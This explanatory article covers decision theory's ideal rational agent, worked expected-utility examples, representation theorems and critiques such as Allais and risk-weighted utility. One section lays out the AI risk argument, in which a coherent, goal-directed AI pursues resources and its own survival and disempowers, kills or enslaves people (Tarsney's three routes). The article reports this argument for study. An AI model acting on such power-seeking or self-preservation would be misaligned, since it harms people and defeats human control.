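# Idealised rational agents in decision theory and their use in AI risk arguments

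## What an ideal rational agent is and why it matters for AI risk

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Its standard model is the ideal rational agent, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number, called a utility, to each possible result. The agent always picks an option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. It has unlimited computing power, so it can solve even enormous problems exactly.

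The model originated in the study of gambling. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea of maximising expected value, then measured in money, to letters between Pascal and Fermat in 1654. Economists later used expected utility to explain consumer demand and insurance, and many philosophers treat it as a theory of practical rationality. Since the late 2000s, some researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system will come to behave like the ideal agent, and that it will then probably pursue some goal of its own at humanity's expense.

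### A decision worked with numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility theory with the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. It divides the decision into acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the walker's options, which are to take the umbrella or leave it at home. The states are facts outside the walker's control, here rain or no rain. The outcomes are what the walker ends up with and cares about for its own sake. Each state has a probability, and each outcome has a utility.

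| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

Each act gives the walker a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Leaving the umbrella is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of a soaking and a 0.4 chance of a dry walk with free hands. Taking it is a lottery too, though a dull one, since the outcome is the same either way. The expected utilities are:

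- Take: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The ideal agent therefore takes the umbrella. In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over all the states *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of a state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome that the act produces in that state. This simple form assumes that the act has no bearing on which state holds. Carrying an umbrella does not keep the rain away.

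A preference ranks one option against another, and a utility function gives each outcome a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it. The size of the gaps between the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose the utilities were 8 for dry with free hands, 4 for dry but encumbered and 2 for wet. The order has not changed, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the ideal agent leaves it at home.

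The two sets of utilities differ in how likely a dry walk must be before the walker gives up the umbrella. In the first set, 5 is halfway between 0 and 10, so the walker needs at least an even chance of a dry walk without it. In the second, 4 is only a third of the way from 2 to 8, so a one-in-three chance is enough. The actual chance, 0.4, falls between these thresholds, so the walker takes the umbrella with the first set and leaves it with the second. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, would not change the thresholds, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change how warm anything is.

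Utility differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Utility also doesn't have to measure the agent's own pleasure. A parent who would die to save a child can maximise expected utility, as long as the child's survival ranks high enough in the parent's preferences. The theory constrains how an agent's preferences fit together but leaves their content open, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to model a machine without knowing what goals it will have.

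The probabilities usually stand for the agent's own degrees of belief, so a walker who has misread the forecast can choose rationally and still get wet.

### Calculating expected utility and acting as if one did

An observer can describe the walker as an expected utility maximiser even if the walker never calculates expected utility. With the first set of utilities, taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of rain. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5. So a person who has never heard of utility, but takes an umbrella whenever the forecast puts rain above 50%, makes the same choices as someone who does the calculation.

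*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) draws the same distinction for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans. One could claim that these systems will contain an explicit utility function and explicit degrees of belief, compute the expected utility of each available act, and choose the act with the highest. A weaker claim is that they will act as if they did this, whatever their internal structure. Bales works with the weaker claim because it is enough for predicting behaviour. It is a serious option because of representation theorems, which show that preferences obeying certain axioms can always be described as maximising expected utility.

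The weaker claim also affects what "preference" means. Thoma distinguishes between preferences as judgements about which option is more worth choosing and preferences as dispositions to choose. Someone who has always lived in Germany may never have judged whether Nebraska would be a better home than Wyoming, but might still be disposed to pick one if forced to. Writers on AI risk often mean the disposition, since they can then discuss a machine's preferences without deciding whether it makes judgements.

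However, an "as if" description holds only over the situations it covers. Suppose the walker is heading to a job interview, so that a soaking is worth −10 instead of 0. An agent that calculates expected utility will now take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. The person with the 50% rule will still wait for 50%, so the old description no longer fits them once its utilities are updated. Two agents can therefore make the same choice in every case observed so far and still choose differently in the next one.

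### Three uses of the ideal

The ideal agent can serve as a standard of rationality, by which an action is rational if it has the highest expected utility of those available. It can also be used to predict what people, firms or machines will do. Finally, it can serve as a blueprint, a procedure for a person to follow or for engineers to build into a machine. Thoma distinguishes similar uses in human decision-making, and one of Thoma's examples helps show how they differ.

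Someone is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. A year on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, a year on an unseaworthy one has 20, and staying at home has 100. The expected utility of going is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than 100, so the person should go if the standard is maximising expected utility.

It does not follow that the person will go. Someone who slightly misjudges the chance that the boat is seaworthy, putting it at 40%, gets a figure of 92 and stays at home. Someone else may stay at home out of fear, without doing any sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real-life situations. This leaves open whether people ought to choose by it.

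The calculation has a different problem as a blueprint, because the table is far too small. The would-be sailor also cares about money, about missing friends, and about how bad the next winter at home will be. Every possible bank balance adds new states and outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a classic version of the theory, wanted an outcome to describe everything that might happen to the person, and no ordinary person can fill in a table like that. If most people estimate expected utilities badly and do better with simple rules of thumb, then, as Thoma observes, the theory could be a good standard but a bad guide to action. The ideal can also predict choices without guiding them. It correctly predicts the choices of the person with the umbrella rule, who never used it as a procedure.

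The difference between a standard of rationality and a prediction about behaviour matters most in arguments about AI. Anyone who predicts that advanced AI will do something because a rational agent would do it has to explain what would push a real machine towards that standard.

### The risk argument in steps

Several authors have offered such an explanation. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. Bales credits Omohundro with first sketching the argument and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with developing it. Combined with later claims about what AI systems will want, the argument runs as follows.

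1. **Capable AI systems will avoid self-defeating choices.** An agent with certain patterns of preference will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences, which decision theorists call a money pump. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and they will keep and improve the most competent ones. Choices of this kind are a form of incompetence, so they should disappear.

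2. **They will therefore act as expected utility maximisers.** This step rests on coherence arguments. In the version given in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent that avoids all such predictable losses must be maximising expected utility.

3. **The utility function of such a system will express a goal.** The system will be goal-directed, meaning that it will act so as to bring about certain outcomes across many different circumstances. AI Impacts treats this as a further claim, separate from the claim that the system's preferences are coherent.

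4. **That goal will probably be narrow.** It will depend on a few features of the world and give no weight to the rest, as with the stock example of a machine that wants only to make paperclips.

5. **Pursuing the goal will harm people.** A system far more capable than humans would use the world for its own purpose, and people would lose their power, their resources or their lives.

Two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom support the last two steps. *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is meant to answer the objection that a very intelligent machine would see for itself that its goal was a poor one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and its own survival. This is meant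 to explain why even a harmless-sounding goal could bring a machine into conflict with people.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds a premise that the five steps leave implicit. Developers will try to give their systems good goals, so the argument also needs the premise that they will find it hard to be confident they have succeeded before a system is in use. Tarsney then distinguishes three ways in which step 5 could come true. People might lose control of their future to a system that gained power over them, which would be a catastrophe in itself. The system might keep that power and achieve a final goal that is terrible for humanity. Or the system might do harm in gaining power, if the surest way to gain it were to kill or enslave anyone who could threaten the system.

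### A model still in use

Researchers who doubt parts of this argument still use the ideal agent as a model. Tarsney is sceptical that avoiding sure losses turns a system into an expected utility maximiser, but assumes expected utility maximisation when analysing power-seeking. Tarsney describes this assumption as substantive, but also as the standard one about instrumental rationality in machine learning and AI safety. Bales rejects the argument for steps 1 and 2 as it stands, but recommends keeping expected utility theory as one of several models, alongside game theory, looser notions of goal-directedness, and models from cognitive science that treat the mind as a predictor of its own inputs.

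Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to the picture of an intelligent agent whose single overriding goal determines everything it does. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, absorb many different human values from their training text, and Heylighen argues that no single utility function could capture those values.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026), a survey intended to bring mathematicians into the field, gives the fullest recent statement of the model. It presents two mathematical views of what an agent is, the first of which is the utility maximiser. This agent never sees the state of the world directly. At each step it receives a noisy observation, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and acts. Its policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history of observations and actions, and the ideal agent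 follows the policy with the highest expected utility over all possible futures.

The second view comes from theoretical neuroscience and treats an agent as a predictor that acts to make its predictions come true. The agent's goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. For example, a person who strongly "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The two views partly overlap. Levine shows that the logarithm of the goal distribution behaves as a utility function, so part of the predictor's task is ordinary expected utility maximisation. The predictor also values gaining information for its own sake, whereas a utility maximiser values information only as a means to higher utility.

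The first view also produces results. One theorem in the survey, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, shows what an observer can learn about an agent's model of the world from its choices. Suppose an agent picks one of two medical treatments and scores a point for curing the patient. A hidden factor determines which treatment works. The experimenter gradually changes the probability of that factor, tells the agent the new probability each time, and notes when the agent switches treatments. At that point the two treatments have equal expected utility, so the experimenter can solve the resulting equation for the agent's estimates of how well each one works. Under suitable conditions, repeating this across many such changes recovers an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters to the agent's score.

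The method requires knowing the agent's utility function beforehand. Without further assumptions, an observer cannot infer both what an agent wants and what it believes from its behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two fit the same choices. Knowing how developers trained the agent is not enough either. Reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, but an agent trained this way often does not adopt the reward as its own utility function. Levine judges that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

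## How axioms about choice produce utilities and probabilities

The umbrella example began with its utilities and probabilities already filled in, including a utility of 0 for a soaking and 10 for a dry walk. Nobody can observe those utilities directly, so decision theorists start from preferences, which people can report or reveal by choosing, and use representation theorems to derive utilities from them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these theorems in 1944. It takes the probabilities as given, and later theorems derive those from preferences too.

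As the umbrella example showed, utilities have to represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got that information from preferences over lotteries.

### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent. The expression *p*A + (1−*p*)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and B otherwise. A and B can be outcomes or further lotteries.

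| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The rankings line up in a single order, with no cycles |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then B ~ *p*A + (1−*p*)C for some *p* from 0 to 1 | Some gamble between the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the middle one |
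| Independence | For any C and any *p* above 0, A ≽ B if and only if *p*A + (1−*p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1−*p*)C | Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change the ranking |

Each of these axioms has critics. Completeness requires an agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them, even when the options are teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Some philosophers argue against transitivity on the grounds that different comparisons can depend on different features. A buyer might judge car B at least as good as car A for speed, and car C at least as good as car B for safety, yet prefer A to C for its looks. The philosopher John Broome replies that the value of a fully described car cannot depend on which other car it is compared with.

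Continuity implies that there is some chance of death that a person would accept for ten dollars. People would take a small risk of death by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, though many deny that they would accept any such risk. The axiom fails for anyone who gives an outcome infinite value, as Pascal did with eternal life, because they would prefer even a tiny chance of it to any finite prize. Philosophers have defended the other three axioms with money pumps, but Bales notes that nobody has found one for continuity.

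### Building a utility scale

If a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, we can give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 75%, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

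These numbers rank lotteries the traveller has never considered. Suppose a red ticket gives a 40% chance of Cardiff, 40% of Bangkok and 20% of Amsterdam, while a blue ticket gives a 90% chance of Bangkok and 10% of Amsterdam.

- Red: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7
- Blue: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.675

The axioms require the traveller to prefer the red ticket. The traveller ranks Bangkok equal to a 75% chance of Cardiff, so by independence we can swap one for the other inside each ticket without making the ticket better or worse. The red ticket then gives a 70% chance of Cardiff, which is the original 40% plus three quarters of the 40% chance of Bangkok. The blue ticket gives a 67.5% chance. The alternative in both cases is Amsterdam, so the traveller prefers the higher chance of Cardiff, and by transitivity the same ranking holds for the original tickets. On this scale, the expected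 utility of a lottery is the chance of the best outcome that the agent ranks equal to the lottery.

The general theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as high an expected utility as B. EJT stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such utility function exists for an agent that violates even one of the axioms.

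The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary, since shifting or stretching the whole scale changes no decision. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, still three quarters of the way up. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales, so the sizes of steps can be meaningfully compared. But it is meaningless to say that Cardiff is a third better than Bangkok, because the ratio of their utilities is 1.33 on the original scale and 1.25 on the new one.

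For the same reason, the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two travellers could give identical answers to every question about lotteries even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely thinks it the least bad option. Adding up utilities across people, as the economist John Harsanyi did when he used these axioms to support utilitarianism, requires further assumptions.

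### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms do not favour Cardiff or any other city, so a traveller who ranked cities by their number of pigeons could satisfy all four. Decision theorists disagree about what the utilities are. Some think they measure something real, such as the strength of a desire, while others treat them as a convenient summary of preferences. The measuring procedure does not settle this disagreement, because a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok might reflect a great liking for Bangkok or a great dislike of gambling.

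The theorem also does not show that anyone ought to obey the axioms, only what follows if they do. EJT points out that it contains nothing about losses or exploitation. The case for obeying the axioms has to come from their own appeal or from a separate argument. Independence is quite appealing in the abstract, but many people abandon it when they face a particular pair of choices.

### The Allais choices

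The French economist Maurice Allais published the problem in 1953. The philosopher Buchak (2017) uses a version with prizes of $1 million and $5 million in *Replies to Commentators*. We can picture each lottery as the random draw of a number from 1 to 100, as Ahmed does in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*.

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice:** certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
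| **First choice:** 99% gamble | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Second choice:** 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| **Second choice:** 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People typically take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The usual explanation is that it would be foolish to risk getting nothing when a million is guaranteed. In the second choice the player will probably get nothing anyway, so a much bigger prize is worth one extra percentage point of risk.

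No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, and write *u*₁ and *u*₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the certain million requires *u*₁ > 0.89*u*₁ + 0.1*u*₅, which simplifies to 0.11*u*₁ > 0.1*u*₅. Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires 0.1*u*₅ > 0.11*u*₁, which contradicts the first inequality.

The table shows where independence fails. Within each choice, the two lotteries pay the same amount on numbers 12 to 100, so under independence that column should not affect the player's preference. The two choices are identical in the remaining columns, so a player who takes the certain $1 million should also take the 11% chance of $1 million.

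The Allais pattern is common, and many people endorse the reasoning behind it. Buchak cites two experiments that MacCrimmon reported in 1968, in which subjects chose between the options and then picked which of two prepared arguments they found more logical. About 40% made the Allais choices in each experiment, but 80% picked the argument for those choices in the first experiment and 50% did in the second, which presented the options in less numerical terms. So some subjects who had chosen as the theory recommends still found the argument for the Allais choices more logical.

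Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's 2013 book, lists three possible responses: give up expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Redescription starts from the thought that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million than it otherwise would. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the last column no longer reduces the two choices to the same one, and the contradiction disappears. But a similar move can make almost any pattern of choice consistent with the axioms. If every apparent violation only shows that the outcomes need a finer description, the axioms rule nothing out. Defenders of redescription therefore need to limit which differences between outcomes an agent can reasonably care about.

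### Weighting by risk

Buchak gives up expected utility theory instead. In her risk-weighted version an agent has a risk function *r* as well as utilities and probabilities. To evaluate a lottery, list its outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least. Then add each step up in utility, weighted by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well:

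REU = *u*(*x*₁) + Σ *r*(P(at least *x*ᵢ)) × [*u*(*x*ᵢ) − *u*(*x*ᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from *i* = 2 to *n*. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 0.25, so the agent leans towards options with a good worst case. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, the 99% gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901.

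| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Certain million | 1 | 1 |
| 99% gamble | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The risk-weighted column reproduces the Allais choices. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the economist John Quiggin published the same formula in 1982 to describe how people choose, and that Buchak reinterpreted it as a standard of rationality. Buchak requires *r* to be continuous and to strictly increase from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1, so improving any possible outcome improves the lottery, though not necessarily in proportion to the outcome's probability. Easwaran extends the theory to agents that give infinite weight to the worst or best case but still respond to improvements elsewhere.

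In one defence of the orthodox theory, James Joyce attributes the Allais choices to two irrational habits, weighing losses more heavily than gains and letting the wording of a problem affect what counts as a loss. Buchak agrees that people do this but denies that it fully explains the choices. The most direct evidence is limited. In Oliver's 2003 study of health outcomes, 14 of 38 subjects showed the Allais pattern, and seven of these explained both of their choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mix of both.

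Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. If it does so by including an option's riskiness in the description of its outcomes, it again needs a limit on how outcomes can be redescribed.

Another objection concerns randomising. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, argue that an agent who is indifferent between two options should not mind letting a coin decide between them. Risk-weighted agents can violate this principle. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², an agent values a certain outcome of utility 0.25 the same as a gamble with a 50% chance of utility 1 and a 50% chance of 0. A fair coin toss between these two options gives a 25% chance of 1, a 50% chance of 0.25 and a 25% chance of 0. Its risk-weighted value is 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is less than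 0.25, so the agent would give something up to avoid the toss. This is hard to explain as prudence, since the agent would happily accept either result.

### Probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has only her own judgement of how likely bad weather is. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to infer such judgements from preferences, completing a project that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926.

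Savage's agent ranks acts, which are assignments of outcomes to states of the world. If the walker prefers winning a prize when it rains to winning the same prize when it doesn't, the walker must think rain more likely than not. Coin tosses can turn this comparison into a number. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the walker does not care which of them a prize depends on. If the walker prefers a bet on rain to a bet on 614 of the sequences, but prefers a bet on 615 of them to one on rain, the walker's probability of rain lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or about 0.6. More tosses would narrow the range further.

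Savage needed six axioms for this to work in general.

1. The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, the agent's preference between them depends only on what happens if it does occur. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
3. The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state holds.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
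5. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
6. The states divide so finely that changing an act's outcome in a small enough event, even to something terrible, never reverses a strict preference.

Preferences that satisfy all six axioms determine a unique probability for each event. Every act then amounts to a lottery with known probabilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives the utilities.

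Savage's sure-thing principle plays the same role as the independence axiom. Let *f*ᴇ*h* be the act that has the outcomes of *f* if event E occurs and those of *h* if it does not. The principle requires that, for any acts *f*, *g*, *h* and *j*, *f*ᴇ*h* ≽ *g*ᴇ*h* if and only if *f*ᴇ*j* ≽ *g*ᴇ*j*. The Allais choices violate it when E is the event of drawing a number from 1 to 11. Buchak's representation theorem keeps essentially all of Savage's other axioms but replaces this one with a weaker principle.

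This is again only an "as if" description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, a different formula might represent the same preferences and match the agent's psychology better.

### Small worlds

Nobody can fill in the detailed tables that Savage's theory calls for, so in practice he applied it to "small worlds", simplified decisions that group many detailed possibilities together. Buchak gives the example of spending $200 on a bicycle, which might lead to fitness or to injury. Suppose fitness has a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 10, and injury has a probability of 0.1 and a utility of −20. The bicycle then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A small-world table can list it as a single outcome with a utility of 7, and any gamble with the bicycle as a prize will have the same expected utility as if the table had listed fitness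 and injury separately. However, the simplified table is accurate only if the 7 is, and finding that figure takes the detailed calculation that the small world was meant to avoid.

Risk-weighted utility does not allow this kind of grouping. If a table listed the 50% chance of utility 1 in the coin toss above as a single outcome worth 0.25, the toss would come out at 0.25 instead of the correct 0.1875. Buchak accepts that her theory applies only to the "grand world", in which outcomes are fully detailed.

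Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg have used this against her account of the Allais choices. They argue that a million dollars is itself a gamble, since a life with the money could still go well or badly. They replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible results, centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form *p*ˣ produced the Allais choices. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 did produce them, but a person with such narrow curves would have to be almost perfectly certain that life would go better with the million than without it.

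Buchak replies that the curve for a million dollars should have a high peak and a long thin tail on the bad side, rather than a bell shape, because the money mainly makes the worst results less likely. With skewed curves, and with $5 million only 1.3 times as good as $1 million, *r*(*p*) = *p*² yields the Allais choices for standard deviations up to 0.17. She also argues that people in thought experiments treat the prizes as having fixed worth. This second reply protects her account of the intuition, but it means accepting that the intuition might be misplaced for anyone offered a real million.

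### When utility depends on the state

Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If someone is indifferent between winning a bottle of lemonade if the weekend is hot and winning it if the weekend is cold, Savage would conclude that they think hot and cold weather equally likely. But they may value lemonade three times as much in the heat and give heat a probability of only 0.25. They would still be indifferent, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Both descriptions predict the same choice in every bet on the weather with lemonade as the prize.

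Expected utility depends only on the product of each state's probability and the utility of the outcome in that state. An observer can therefore always triple every utility in one state, cut that state's probability to a third, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The ranking of acts stays the same, so the observer cannot tell from preferences alone which set of probabilities and utilities is right.

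The natural repair is to include the weather in the outcome, as in "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's proof uses every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that yields lemonade in hot weather on a cold weekend. It is hard to see how anyone could have a sensible preference about such an act. Later work has reduced the number of artificial acts that the proof needs. Gaifman and Liu, whose 2018 result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, proved essentially the same theorem using only two constant acts, which are acts that each have the same outcome in every state.

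### The Jeffrey–Bolker version

Savage's theory also assumes that the agent's act has no influence on which state holds. Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and the states are a long life and a short one. A long life is worth 10 with smoking and 8 without, and a short life 2 with smoking and 0 without. Smoking is better in both states, so someone using the table carelessly would recommend it. That would be a mistake, because smoking makes a short life more likely. Savage would have to redraw the table with states that smoking cannot affect, such as how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco. But choosing those states requires knowing the agent's beliefs about smoking and health, which the theory was supposed to derive.

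The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this in 1965 by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, meaning things that can be true or false. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true. If a long life has a probability of 0.5 for someone who smokes and 0.8 for someone who quits, the figures are:

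- Smoke: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- Quit: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the matching representation theorem in 1966. It keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and adds two axioms about propositions that cannot both be true. The first, averaging, requires that "one or the other is true" never rank above both propositions or below both. The second, impartiality, in effect tests whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that impartiality was less intuitive, writing that it "is there because we need it".

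The representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory does not require preferences about impossible acts, but it determines probabilities less precisely. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences and disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices regard this as a serious defect. James Joyce defends this feature of the theory because he thinks reasonable conditions on preference should not be enough to fix a person's beliefs.

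### A Dutch book

Another argument for probabilities is based on betting losses. Suppose a walker has a degree of belief of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it will not, and will pay up to $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains and up to $6 for one that pays $10 if it does not. A bookmaker sells the walker both tickets for $12. Exactly one of them pays out, so the walker collects $10 and loses $2 whatever the weather. If both degrees of belief had been 0.4, the bookmaker could have bought the two tickets from the walker at $4 each and collected $10 on one of them, for a guaranteed profit of $2.

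Decision theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit unless the two degrees of belief add up to 1, as probabilities must. In general, given the assumption about prices, an agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A similar argument supports the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

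The Dutch book argument does not show that a person's beliefs are reasonable. Someone walking in a monsoon who gives rain a probability of 0.01 and no rain 0.99 is safe from a Dutch book. EJT adds that the argument does not constrain preferences. A person can have degrees of belief that obey every rule of probability and still make the Allais choices, or have no settled ranking of two careers.

The argument also assumes that the price an agent will pay measures how strongly it believes something. Suppose a risk-weighted agent has *r*(*p*) = *p*², utility proportional to money, and a probability of 0.6 for rain. It values the ticket that pays $10 if it rains at 0.6² × $10 = $3.60. Inferring its belief from that price would give a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.6.

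### Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. EJT gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If the person had been indifferent at first, they would now prefer the egg with the dollar. A lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one option is called a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out.

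Economists who define preference as a disposition to choose often treat completeness as automatic, because a person forced to choose will always choose something. EJT rejects this because someone who picks the egg in a forced choice may have picked arbitrarily. Only the test with the extra dollar can distinguish indifference from a gap in that person's preferences.

A single utility function cannot represent a gap. If it gave the egg and the album the same number, adding the dollar to the egg would put the egg ahead. To see how a set of utility functions can represent a gap, suppose the owner can see the two objects in two ways.

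| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 10 | 6 |
| Egg plus a dollar | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Album | 6 | 10 |

The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. So the owner prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. The two functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, and adding the dollar to the egg changes neither order, so the owner still prefers neither. Each function is one way the owner could complete the ranking without contradiction. Many decision theorists who reject completeness still hold that a rational agent's preferences must allow at least one such completion.

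Utilities like these do not always single out a choice. If the options also include a painting worth 7 on both functions, one widely accepted rule allows all three objects, because it forbids an option only if the agent prefers another available option to it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option should also be best on at least one function in the set, which excludes the painting. A more cautious rule picks the option with the highest minimum utility, which is the painting, since the egg and the album both have a minimum of 6. If the owner can toss a coin between the egg and the album, the toss is worth 8 on both functions, and all three rules reject the painting.

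The same method can represent the beliefs of an agent with too little evidence to settle on one probability for an event such as rain. The agent can have a set of probability functions, and its preferences then correspond to a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function.

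## How utilitarians build one value scale for everyone

The axioms of expected utility theory give each agent a separate utility scale, but utilitarians want a single scale for everyone. In their view, one state of affairs is better than another if it contains more total well-being, and people should bring about the best state of affairs they can. Utilitarians have traditionally called well-being "utility", the same word decision theorists use for the numbers they derive from preferences. The shared word can make it seem that rationality requires adding up everyone's well-being.

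### Two things called utility

Jeremy Bentham, who made utilitarianism widely known in 1789, identified well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain. He said to sum the good an act does to each person, sum the bad, and "take the balance". In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for such sums, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. If a cup of tea lifts Ann's mood by three noticeable steps and Bob's by two, it gives Ann more pleasure. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* still uses this unit to defend comparisons between people. By this measure, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same rise in income.

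Decision-theoretic utility represents a person's preferences between lotteries, and it can differ from well-being. Suppose Ann's life could contain 0, 25 or 100 units of well-being, and she is indifferent between 25 for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 0. Her decision-theoretic utility for the middle life is then halfway between her utilities for the worst and best lives, though the middle life contains only a quarter of the well-being of the best one.

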